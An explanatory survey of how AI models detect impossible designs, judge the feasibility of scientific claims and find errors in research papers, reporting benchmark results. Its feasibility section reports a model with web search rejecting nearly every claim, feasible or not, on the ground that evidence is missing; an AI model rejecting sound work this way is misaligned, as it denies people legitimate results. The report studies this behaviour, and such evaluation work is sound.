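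The clearest result came when Yang and Wang asked a simpler question. They made 40 new beam designs and 40 new disk designs, half of each impossible, and asked only whether each design could reach the given load or speed without collapsing or bursting. Opus 5 identified all 40 impossible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, identified all 20 impossible ones. Neither model called a possible design impossible.

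The same models accepted many of the same designs when they had to give full answers. With the reworded single status, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40, including all ten beams that were only 0.03% or 0.1% past collapse. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of its 20 and gave no answer for another 6. So these models can judge whether such a design is possible, and a full-answer test badly underestimates that ability.

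The two models may be failing for different reasons. Of the 21 replies in which Opus 5 accepted one of these designs, ten stated the violation and five more gave a limit below the stated value. Opus 5 seems to fail largely at turning what it found into a status. None of the full answers in which Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted one of these designs gave the limit. Gemini may never have compared the stated value with the limit, though the visible text does not show everything that influences an answer.

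Yang and Wang suggest that a company could run a feasibility check before it accepts a full answer, but they caution that someone should first test how much the check adds. The question also gave the model both the figure to examine and the limit to compare it with. In a patent application or a grant proposal, a person or a program would have to identify both for every claim. Asking only about feasibility also helped GPT-6-Luna less. It caught 14 of 20 impossible disks, though it no longer raised false alarms.

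Another version of the test put the correct limit on a reference sheet and stated whether the design was above or below it. Models rejected the impossible designs in 159 of 160 replies, but they could have done this by following the word "above" without using any mechanics. Even with the sheet, GPT-6-Luna rejected at least half of the valid disks.

### Unstable results and the price of a better prompt

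A model that scores well one day may score much worse the next. In the 30-pair test, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed twins in three runs. About a day after the first collection began, Yang and Wang started a new one with the same prompts, model name and software, and Opus 5 rejected only 12. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems, so it had not become worse at mechanics. Anthropic may have changed the model behind the name, or scores may naturally vary more than three runs can show.

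The drop also removed most of the apparent improvement between versions. In the first comparison, Opus 5 made 23 rejections and Opus 4.8 made 7, but the new counts were 12 and 9. Anyone who relies on a model for this work would have to test it repeatedly, and again after every change to the service.

Changing the status from "cannot solve" to "flawed", and asking for the type of defect and a reason, made a large difference in that second collection. It also had a cost:

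| Model | Flawed twins rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed twins rejected, "flawed" | Valid twins solved, "cannot solve" | Valid twins solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

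False alarms explain only part of the fall in solved problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had two each, but Sonnet 5.5 had none, so it must have accepted five valid problems and failed to answer them correctly. The fall may not matter for a reviewer whose only job is to find flaws. But for an engineering assistant that also has to solve valid problems, the new format was a large gain with Opus 5 and a slight loss with Sonnet 5.5, which handled both halves of a pair correctly 26 times with the old format and 25 times with the new one.

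### How far these findings reach

The rejection counts come from fixed rules, but the judgments about what a reply recognised are less certain. In the 30-pair study, two AI models classified the misses and a third settled their disagreements. In the margin study, a text-matching rule did most of the labelling. An AI model checked a sample and agreed with the rule on 83 of 94 replies. No human expert checked either set of labels.

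The range of problems is also narrow. There were five kinds of paired problem, and Yang and Wang chose most of them because Sonnet 5 had failed similar ones, which makes comparisons with that model unfair. The margin study used only two kinds. Every problem was short, purely textual and complete, with one flaw and a question that depended on it. In a long proposal, the same impossible load would appear among many sound figures, and the model might never be asked for a quantity that exposes it. But a reviewer would normally ask the model to look for flaws, and most of the problems here included no such request.

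### False premises and unanswerable questions in other fields

Models behave similarly outside engineering. Yang and Wang summarise earlier work in which models rarely objected to a false premise unprompted, but did so more often when told to check. They also cite tests by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models complied with medical requests they could identify as illogical. Some of those models refused more often when given explicit permission to do so.

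Many older tests don't control for difficulty by pairing each sound question with a flawed version of it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that the unanswerable questions in collections such as the reading test SQuAD 2.0 were written separately from the answerable ones. A model might then fail because the question is harder in some other way. The paper instead uses language puzzles and makes each one unsolvable by deleting a single example. Image tests can also use pairs. *Dr. No* (2026) describes one such test, MM-UPD, in which the correct option may be missing, the options may not fit the question, or the question may not fit the picture.

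The closest parallel to the engineering results comes from questions with missing information, including medical ones. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that the models they tested declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Extra training raised one model, Qwen3-30B, from 21.1% to 63.6%, but its reasoning showed that it had detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases. If it declined only where it had detected missing information, it still answered about 18% of the questions where it had done so.

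A model seems to have some of the relevant information before it writes anything. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit (2026)* measured, at the end of each question, whether a model's internal state leaned towards answering or declining. This predicted what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but the state still leaned towards answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones. The share was 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion, both far smaller than the leading systems.

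Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by training models to decide first whether a question is answerable, and to stop if it is not. The training rewarded justified refusals and penalised needless ones, whereas Yang and Wang's scoring prompt gave both zero. After training, the models declined almost every question in which they had detected missing information. The method resembles a feasibility check before a full answer, except that the model learns to run the check itself.

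It is unclear whether such training would help with impossible designs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) distinguishes questions that omit a needed fact, questions whose supporting text omits it, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. In six open-weight models, the internal signal that a question is unanswerable carried over well between sets of questions that were unanswerable for the same reason. A problem about an overloaded beam fits none of these categories, because it includes every fact needed to show that the beam cannot stand.

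## Judging feasibility when no formula settles it

A checker could calculate the collapse load of each overloaded beam, but many technical claims have no limit that can be calculated. Suppose an inventor says that a little gallium makes an iron alloy tougher. A checker can't use an equation to rule this out, but a metallurgist would expect the opposite. Gallium melts at 29.8 °C, so it is liquid at the temperatures where people make alloys. The liquid seeps along the boundaries between the metal's grains, leaves thin gallium-rich films there, and makes the alloy easier to crack. Costello and colleagues give models this argument in a worked example of a claim that deserves the lowest score.

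A judgment like this depends on what researchers have seen in similar materials. The argument is strong, but each step could have an exception, and nobody can calculate how far the claim is from being achievable.

### How experts rate a claim, and how often they agree

Ten materials scientists wrote the 197 claims in *SFBench*. Of these, 61 are about aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about a family of superconductors called A15. A claim counts as feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve it using current science and technology. A score of +2 means the expert is 95% confident the claim is feasible, and −2 means the expert is 95% confident it is infeasible. A score of +1 or −1 means the expert leans that way with moderate doubts, and 0 means there is no strong argument either way.

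The superconducting alloy with magnetic elements, described earlier, scored −2. It is a high-entropy alloy, which mixes several elements in comparable amounts, and up to 80% of its atoms would be magnetic at the temperature in question. A15 superconductors are especially vulnerable to magnetism because they depend on strong coupling between electrons and crystal vibrations. The expert's argument applies only to conventional superconductivity.

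The experts found infeasible claims much easier to write than feasible ones. They could raise the share of one element until the alloy's structure changed and it became brittle, then claim that somebody had used it for a job that needs a ductile metal. Usually nobody has published anything about that exact alloy, so a model has to reason about it. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or so uncertain that only an experiment would settle them. Real breakthroughs are often this uncertain, so *SFBench* probably contains too few of the claims a checker is most likely to reject by mistake.

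A second expert then scored each claim. Costello and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the gaps between two sets of scores with the gaps that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − D/D₀

Here D is the average squared gap between the two scores for the same claim, and D₀ is what that average would be if each expert's scores were shuffled among the claims. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. With scores spread evenly over the five levels, D₀ is 4.

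The experts' first scores gave a kappa of 0.56. If the scores were evenly spread, that corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.3 points, which is large on a scale from −2 to +2. When one expert scored a claim as feasible and the other scored it as infeasible, the author revised the wording and could also change the score, and the second expert scored it again. Kappa then rose to 0.74, which corresponds to a typical gap of about one point.

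Clearer wording explains some of that rise, but authors may also have moved towards their colleague's opinion. Ordinary documents, such as patent applications, aren't rewritten to help reviewers agree, so 0.56 is probably the better guide to them. Even that may be too high, because Costello's team asked experts to write claims that a colleague could reasonably assess. The team did this because experts in the same subfield often lacked the specialist knowledge to judge each other's claims. The team suggests that models may have an advantage here, because human experts are very accurate on narrow topics but only moderately accurate outside them.

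### How models score on the same claims

Costello and colleagues tested three successive OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, without web search. Agreement with the experts improved with newer models but stayed below the experts' agreement with each other. Each model gave much the same scores in all three of its runs, so asking it again would correct few of its mistakes.

More recently, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026), in *SMART*, tested mostly small models. They left out the claims with a score of 0 and asked for a yes or no on the other 183. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on feasible and infeasible claims, so guessing gives 50%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini scored 71.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 65.4%. Neither model is close to the strongest of late 2026, so the best models would probably score higher.

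Vallurupalli and Ferraro also tried a more structured method. A model picks out up to five things the claim depends on and plays an expert on each. It writes pairs of opposite statements about them, such as that a protein promotes or inhibits a process. It then discards the statements it labels false and uses the rest to judge the claim. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 75.0% but made no difference to Haiku 4.5's.

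Many correct rejections were poorly reasoned, with the model calling a claim infeasible only because it knew of no evidence for it. Vallurupalli and Ferraro had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, read the explanations, and withdrew credit for these rejections. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell to 60.0% with ordinary reasoning and to 70.2% with the structured method. The filter was a little too strict, since it also removed some rejections in which a model had correctly observed that there was no known reason to believe the claim.

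A simple web search made performance much worse. GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% with search results and 0.3% after the filter. It could get both scores only by rejecting nearly every claim, feasible or not, and citing missing evidence as the reason. This was partly because the model was instructed to judge whether the search results supported the claim, rather than whether a skilled team could achieve it. The experts had deliberately written new claims, so a search would seldom find a paper that confirmed one. In a patent office, a tool like this would flag most original inventions.

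Some models made the opposite mistake and accepted a claim when they knew only part of what it depended on, ignoring the rest. Vallurupalli and Ferraro call this "model positivity". The structured method could encourage it. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, wrote too few statements that counted against the claims, and its score dropped from 64.3% to 54.2%.

### Real findings and altered copies

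An earlier and much larger test uses published results. Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025), in *MATTER-OF-FACT*, had a language model read 500 materials-science papers and write about 8,400 claims in pairs, one true to the paper and one false or infeasible. A materials scientist compared 100 of the claims with their source papers and agreed with 93 of the labels at first, and 99 after a second look at the disagreements.

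Each claim carries the date of its source paper, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. A model therefore had to predict a result from earlier knowledge. The best score was 72%, against 50% for guessing, by Claude Sonnet 3.7. That is a record of mid-2025 models, but the breakdown by type of error is still useful. In this table, a model flags a claim by calling it false or infeasible:

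| Model and help given | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 65% | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 66% | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples and search | 68% | 55% | 18% |
| o4-mini, 20 examples | 71% | 70% | 29% |
| o4-mini, examples and search | 71% | 82% | 40% |
| Sonnet 3.7, 20 examples | 72% | 56% | 13% |
| Sonnet 3.7, examples and search | 71% | 77% | 36% |

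Extra help changed the kind of mistakes the models made far more than the number. Twenty worked examples turned GPT-4o-mini from a lenient checker into a harsh one but raised its accuracy by one point. Search made o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 harsher but GPT-4o-mini more lenient.

The extra false flags that come with search matter more when most claims are sound. Among 100 claims of which 10 are false, Sonnet 3.7 with examples alone would raise about 17 flags, and about 6 would be right. With search, it would raise about 40 flags and catch two more false claims. Accuracy on the test set, where half the claims are false, does not show this difference. Sonnet 3.7 with examples scored 63% on claims about quantities and 78% on qualitative ones.

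The models erred mainly because they didn't know the result. When Jansen and colleagues let them search later literature as well, o4-mini reached 90% and Sonnet 3.7 reached 87%. When given the source paper itself, o4-mini scored 96% and Sonnet 3.7 scored 100%, though Sonnet's score covers only part of the test set.

*MATTER-OF-FACT* is also a loose measure of feasibility. Each false claim contradicts what one paper found, and that does not always make the claim infeasible. If a paper reports that a film stops superconducting above 20 K, the claim that it superconducts at 30 K is false for that film, but a film prepared differently might superconduct at that temperature.

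Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, used 615 of these claims to see which kinds of evidence help. They gave five models either the claim alone or the claim with short extracts from its source paper describing the experiments, the outcomes, or both. With the claim alone, accuracy ranged from 60% for GPT-4o to 68% for GPT-5.1.

Four of the five models did worse when given descriptions of the experiments without their outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67% to 53%, and to 48% when given only half of the descriptions. GPT-5.1 was the exception, at 70%. Mohammadi and colleagues think that models often treat an experiment on the same topic as support for the claim, whether or not it tests the claim. Results from a second collection, in which every claim is feasible, fit this explanation. The same four models accepted more of these claims when given the descriptions,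 with GPT-4o rising from 79% to 98%. This is worrying for anyone who wants to screen grant proposals, which mostly describe experiments that nobody has done yet.

Outcomes were safer but helped surprisingly little. All five models scored between 64% and 66% with the complete set of outcomes, slightly below GPT-5.1's score with no evidence. Jansen's stronger models had scored nearly perfectly when given the full paper, so the extracts probably left out details that the claims depended on.

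### Splitting a claim into parts

DARPA's *SciFy* programme, which funded *SFBench*, tries to divide these judgments into parts that are easier to check. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives the example of a rival country claiming to have armour made from a self-repairing material. The armour must stay solid in both a tropical jungle and the Arctic. If published data or a simulation shows that the material would melt on a hot day, the claim is infeasible, however well the self-repair works.

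One real test claim was that fluorine-containing additives let lithium-ion batteries run at up to 10 V. Ordinary cells charge to a little over 4 V. A checker might ask whether any electrode material works at 10 V, and whether a liquid electrolyte with such an additive could survive repeated charging at that voltage. Each question is narrower than the original claim, and a battery specialist can check the answers separately.

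DARPA's call for proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), asks for systems that plan how to break a claim into parts and then test those parts against literature, data, calculations or simulations. It suggests a separate evaluator that people can inspect. Some claims will be much easier to divide cleanly than others. DARPA expects "Steel can maintain structural integrity up to 400 degrees Celsius" to be easier to assess than a claim that intelligent mines can tell soldiers from civilians.

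Splitting a claim into parts can lead a checker to reject feasible claims, because every part has to pass. Suppose a claim has ten parts and the checker wrongly rejects a sound part 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and one failed part is enough to reject the claim, a fully feasible claim passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A system therefore needs a way to reconsider a failed part before it rejects the whole claim.

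FARSCAPE, one of the *SciFy* systems, uses AI agents to judge whether a claim is feasible. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026), it gives the parts of a claim to as many as 16 agents, which search the literature or test the claim against established physics. A main agent rechecks their evidence, tries to resolve contradictions and combines the findings into a rating from "highly feasible" to "highly infeasible". The output also lists the sources and any questions the system could not answer. A human analyst can challenge or redirect the agents as they work.

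In *SciFy*'s first sprint, on materials science, the teams had 48 hours to assess more than 200 claims. Scientific American reported that all of them reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal. DARPA had asked for a weighted kappa of at least 0.4, which means a typical gap of about 1.5 points if scores are evenly spread. That was a modest goal; the *SFBench* experts agreed with each other more closely than that before they revised anything. Teams were also supposed to beat the best existing AI methods.

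The targets rise to 0.6 for the artificial intelligence sprint and 0.8 for the quantum computing sprint. The quantum target is higher than the 0.74 that the materials experts reached after revision. If quantum experts disagree as much as materials experts do, a system could reason well and still miss the target because the experts' scores would be too inconsistent.

Clayton Kerce, who leads the FARSCAPE team, told Scientific American that the experts changed their assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI analysis. He was recalling the figure from memory, and DARPA was still collating the official numbers. He attributed the changes to the systems' ability to connect more information than a person can hold in mind. It is unclear whether the changes were improvements. Some experts may have learned about a paper they had missed, while others may have given in to a confident, well-written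 argument. A blind review of the changed scores by other specialists, or an experiment on some of the claims, would help distinguish these cases.

Official team scores are still unavailable. DARPA's programme page lists the three sprints without results. In September 2026, Georgia Tech Research Institute described itself as a top performer in the materials sprint but did not give a kappa. Scientific American had reported in the spring that DARPA was evaluating the artificial intelligence sprint and that quantum computing would follow.

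### When an infeasible claim becomes feasible

Physicists long thought iron was harmful to superconductivity, for much the same reason the *SFBench* expert gave. In the 2000s, researchers discovered a family of iron-based superconductors. A checker that relied on the older literature would have had good reason to reject the first reports, but it would have been wrong. The Carnot limit doesn't have this weakness because new materials don't change it.

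Costello and colleagues therefore argue that every feasibility score needs a date, and that a system should use only information available on that date. This makes a test fair, but it doesn't help a reviewer judge a new claim today, because the reviewer has only past evidence and the most valuable claims often depart from it.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. One type of question asked whether researchers would show a certain result by a certain date. Some of these questions described the real advance, and others described an altered version of it. None of the six models scored above 53% on advances from after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Materials science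 was the weakest field, averaging 46.4%.

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 erred towards "yes", most of the others erred towards "no", and only DeepSeek R1's errors were fairly balanced. So a tendency to reject whatever is new doesn't fully explain the low scores. Outdated knowledge doesn't either, because GPT-5.4 did only about one point better on advances from before its cut-off.

Answering the questions also takes more than judging feasibility. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a particular kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", mainly because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.4 judged the result impossible to achieve.

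Wu and colleagues also asked the models when each advance would appear, and all six tended to guess too late. The median error was 4 months for Llama 3.3, 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Some of this error is unavoidable because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore guess too late more often than too early. The large differences between models suggest that excessive caution also contributes.

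In a small comparison on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. But GPT-4o was already an old model, and many of the events had happened before the participants took part. Wu and colleagues told participants to skip anything they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

Georgia Tech Research Institute has built an extension to FARSCAPE that repeats an assessment every day, week or month. It can rerun a single agent on a part of the question where research is moving quickly, without redoing the rest. For the superconducting alloy, that part would be the effect of magnetic elements on superconductivity. A system that had rejected the alloy only because it found no supporting papers would have no particular question to revisit.

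## Finding an unannounced flaw in a full paper

In the tests described so far, models judged short problems or single claims that somebody had already picked out. A patent examiner or journal referee has to find the doubtful statements in a whole document. In 2026 tests on full research papers, the best systems found between 70% and 80% of the known errors, while the best model in a May 2025 test found about 20%. The tests differ too much for the difference in scores to be a reliable measure of progress, and few of the papers concern physics or engineering.

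### Why searching is harder than judging

A technical paper can contain hundreds of statements that might be wrong. A reviewer can't check each one as carefully as a single beam problem, so it has to guess which are worth a calculation. Contradictions are even harder to find because they involve at least two statements, and 200 numerical statements form 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs that might conflict.

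False alarms also accumulate across a full paper, as they do when a checker splits one claim into parts. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound claims. In a sound paper with 200 claims, it would raise two false alarms on average. If its mistakes are independent, it would raise at least one in about 87% of such papers.

Models can also make mistakes when related details are far apart in a paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm by o3 on a materials science paper. The paper recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but used 0.2 in its recipes, and o3 flagged this as a contradiction. The lower figures were for the final mixture, while the higher one was for the acid before dilution. The paper mentioned the best concentration in the final mixture only once and never wrote out the dilution, so o3 apparently failed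 to connect the two figures.

How well models find flaws also depends on their instructions. In an early experiment by Liu and Shah (2023), models such as GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, and did better when told to look for errors. Yang and Wang found the same improvement on short engineering problems. In most of the tests below, the model is therefore told to look for errors, but not where to look.

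### Errors that authors admitted

Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 papers published since 2024. The papers cover ten fields, including physics, engineering and materials science, and average 18 images each. They contain 91 errors, all of which their authors acknowledged. Of these errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

A flag counted as a hit only if it gave the right location and another model, GPT-4.1, matched it to the listed error. Every other flag counted as a false alarm. The best model, o3, reached 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision, so a reader would have had to check about 16 of its flags to find one listed error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.1% recall.

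This scoring could understate the precision of a model that found a real error missing from the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro found one such error, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which made the stated value 10,000 times too small. But experts who reviewed the flags on two of the papers in detail found no other such case, so the low precision was probably mostly due to false flags.

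Whether o3 found an error also depended heavily on chance. With four attempts at each paper, it found 37.8% of the errors at least once, about twice as many as in a single attempt.

Newer models have been tested on only part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) covers the mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of these errors in a single pass. The paper compares this result with o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the improvement. The o3 figure also counts duplicated images, none of which o3 found, and o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors over four attempts. The new grading is also more lenient because it accepts mathematically equivalent descriptions of an error. Models have probably improved on SPOT, but these numbers can't show by how much.

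### Newer tests and higher scores

Admitted errors take a lot of work to collect, so most later tests use errors deliberately planted in real documents. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 make 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with an error that undermines one of the paper's main claims. They discarded errors that the planting model considered too easy or could find itself, which left only 7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was still the best reviewer. It highlighted the faulty passage in 39.1% of cases when it could pick ten passages, but in only 9% when limited to its first choice. It also found 31% of the errors that it had planted and then failed to find during the filtering. The final scoring was more lenient, but the result again suggests that a single search misses errors the model can notice.

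*SciReview*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests models on errors that human experts planted in research texts written by other experts. According to a second *SciReview* abstract, the texts cover science, engineering, technology and mathematics, and a reader has to re-derive something to find each error instead of looking up a fact. Checking a claim against a physical limit takes the same kind of work. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. GPT-5.4's high recall evidently depended on raising many false alarms.

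Better ways of reading a long paper have helped somewhat. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source program that gives a model one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring text and a running summary of definitions, equations, assumptions and claims. In principle, this lets the model compare an efficiency near the end of a paper with a temperature near the beginning. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) has a similar mode with a memory of the whole document. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 received the whole paper and one prompt, so most of the performance came from the model.

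Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got almost the same result in a very different field. With Claude's help, he planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. The weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

The strongest recent evidence on natural errors comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its test, MathErrataBench, contains 200 mathematics preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for solving mathematical problems by computer. The 717 listed issues exclude typos and come mostly from corrections that the authors made in later versions. GPT-6-Astra found 77.4% of the issues, compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 53.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6-Astra also reported about 15 issues per paper, against 2 to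 7 for the others, and the scoring did not penalise extra reports.

GPT-6-Astra found every listed issue in 92 of the 200 papers (46%), about what its recall of 77.4% would predict. The papers have 3.6 listed issues on average, and if the model found each one independently at that rate, it would find them all about 40% of the time (0.774^3.6). So a reviewer that catches most errors can still miss at least one in most papers. The model did better on serious issues, those that could be repaired only with an essentially new proof or a major loss, and found 45 of 47. An impossible central claim would probably be at least this serious.

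The tests differ in who made the errors and what counts as finding one:

| Test | Who made the errors | What counts as a hit | Best recall | Physics or engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | The papers' authors | Right location, and an AI judge agrees it is the same error | 21.1% (o3) | Both, among ten fields |
| Xi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | One of up to ten highlighted passages matches the faulty text | 39.1% (GPT-5) | No, machine learning |
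| *SciReview* | Human experts | Five scoring methods, some with penalties for false alarms | 62% (GPT-5.4) | Science and engineering texts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | The comment quotes the altered text, and an AI judge accepts the explanation | 71.6% (GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview) | Two physics fields out of eight |
| Litvak | Litvak, with Claude's help | An AI judge matches a comment to the error | 71% (GPT-5.5) | No, psychology |
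| *K2-Horizon* | The papers' authors | An AI judge matches a report to the issue | 77.4% (GPT-6-Astra) | Not directly, mostly numerical analysis |

The papers, errors and rules change from row to row, so the recall column can't be read as a record of progress. Comparisons within one test are safer, though not perfect. In Litvak's test, the better GPT-5.4 run caught 60 errors and the better GPT-5.5 run caught 71. In MathErrataBench, GPT-6-Astra scored 23 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol, but GPT-6-Astra ran at its maximum reasoning setting and GPT-5.6-Sol ran at medium.

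### Equations, physical reasoning and figures

Son's team, Nguyen's team and the K2-Horizon team all sort errors by kind, but none has a category for physically impossible claims. The closest results are for equations, algorithms and false statements.

In Nguyen's test, the best system found 85% of the flaws in experiments, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the errors in reasoning. It found only 47% of the local changes to mathematics, such as a flipped sign or an altered number. Reading passage by passage barely helped with these changes, since GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 46%. This is worrying for detecting impossible claims, because changing one number can make a sound design impossible.

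Current models may do better. Nguyen and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which probably hurts most when a check needs a calculation. Their own audit also showed that some of the altered numbers were poor test items. When allowed to reason at length in MathErrataBench, GPT-6-Astra found 78.6% of the issues in theorems and other formal results. Those errors are often broken arguments, though, so the two percentages don't measure the same skill.

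One MathErrataBench issue closely resembles a physically impossible claim. The paper simulates the sizes of protrusions, which can't be negative, with a random process that starts at zero and has a 50% chance of being negative at any later time. The formula is valid for other quantities, so a reviewer notices the flaw only by remembering what the symbol stands for. The benchmark classes this issue as a faulty algorithm. The average model found 36% of the faulty algorithms, compared with 53% of the broken proof steps.

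A model that is good at checking proofs may not be good at this kind of checking either. Claude Opus 5.5 found 61% of the issues in formal results but only 29% of those in algorithms. GPT-6-Astra did about equally well on both.

Evidence on figures is old and limited. In SPOT, GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images over four attempts, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found none. Spotting a copied image is also different from recognizing that a drawing shows an impossible machine. Son and colleagues also tested models on 48 errors that a reader could detect from the text alone. o3's recall was 35% with the figures and 26% without them, so it seems to have used the figures to understand the papers. Most of the weaker models did better without the figures.

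The errors in the later tests are all in text and equations, so these tests don't measure whether the best current models would find a flaw in a drawing inside a long document. The chart-reading scores described earlier are a reason to doubt that they would.

Physics coverage is also thin. Nguyen and colleagues included experimental high-energy physics and atomic physics, but their main results group errors by kind, not by field. They ran the strongest models on 24 papers, with only three from each field, too few for a useful physics score. Another test covers astrophysics with tool-using reviewers, but none of the six tests here has a large set of engineering papers.

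### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors are easier to score because the scorer knows where they are. Natural errors take much more effort to establish. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, for example, uses withdrawn papers, but Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notices often don't say exactly what was wrong.

A planted error may be easier to find because the rest of the paper still fits the original version. If someone changes a temperature in one equation, the correct one may still appear in a table or a later calculation. Nguyen's procedure selects for such cases because it removes changes that look like typos, such as those where nothing later in the paper uses the altered value. A scientist who starts from a wrong temperature, or an inventor who sincerely believes in an impossible machine, will usually carry the mistake through the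 whole paper. This leaves no contradiction to notice, so only an outside check, such as the Carnot limit, would expose the mistake.

Models may also be better at finding errors that models invent. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their recall figures could overstate performance on the errors human experts care about most. *K2-Horizon* warns that planting errors can produce strange ones that no author would make, which could raise or lower the scores.

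Other features make planted errors harder to find. Xi and colleagues deliberately kept errors that the planting model had missed, and the *SciReview* experts adjusted the difficulty of theirs against several leading models. Litvak's first errors were too basic to be useful for comparing models, so he made subtler ones by deleting text. Because the designers chose the difficulty in all three cases, the scores can't be used to predict how many errors a model would find in an ordinary paper.

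Some planted errors aren't real errors. Nguyen's team checked 40 by hand and found 33 valid, two that were not real errors and five that were ambiguous. Xi and colleagues judged 110 of 118 valid. Invalid planted errors lower a good reviewer's score, as the faulty questions in the physics tests do.

The papers used for planting errors also contain natural mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. A flag that matches no planted error may therefore be correct, and counting it as a false alarm would then penalise a model for finding a real mistake.

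Tests built on natural errors have their own biases. SPOT and MathErrataBench include only errors that somebody noticed, so they leave out those that have fooled everybody, which could be the hardest to find. The corrections are also public, so a recent model may have seen some of them during training. Authors may have found some of their mistakes using a language model, which would favour similar models in the test.

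The best test for impossible claims would use real documents whose authors believed in a device that physics rules out. None of these tests does this. MathErrataBench is probably the closest substitute, because its errors come from authors who believed what they wrote. GPT-6-Astra's 77.4% on it is therefore more relevant than a similar score on planted errors, even though the papers are mathematical.

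### Missing information

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, he removed the statement about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data) and the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful referee would ask about these omissions, because without the statements a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

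A false statement appears in the text, but to notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain. Litvak compares his result with AbsenceBench, a test in which models had to identify the parts deleted from a document. They did badly even when they had the original for comparison.

Claims for impossible devices often depend on omissions. If the inventor of the 40% generator left out the cooling temperature, the application might contain no false number. A reviewer who tried to calculate the Carnot limit would immediately notice that the temperature was missing, but one who only read the description for mistakes could easily miss the omission.

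An omitted energy source is harder to detect, since the calculation may run without it. Suppose an inventor describes a pump but forgets to mention its second motor. If the pump lifts more water than the first motor could lift alone, it will seem physically impossible because the description is incomplete.

Similarly, a mathematical proof may rely on a condition that the author never stated or that doesn't hold. MathErrataBench contains 173 such issues, and the average model found 44% of them, nine points below its score on broken proof steps.

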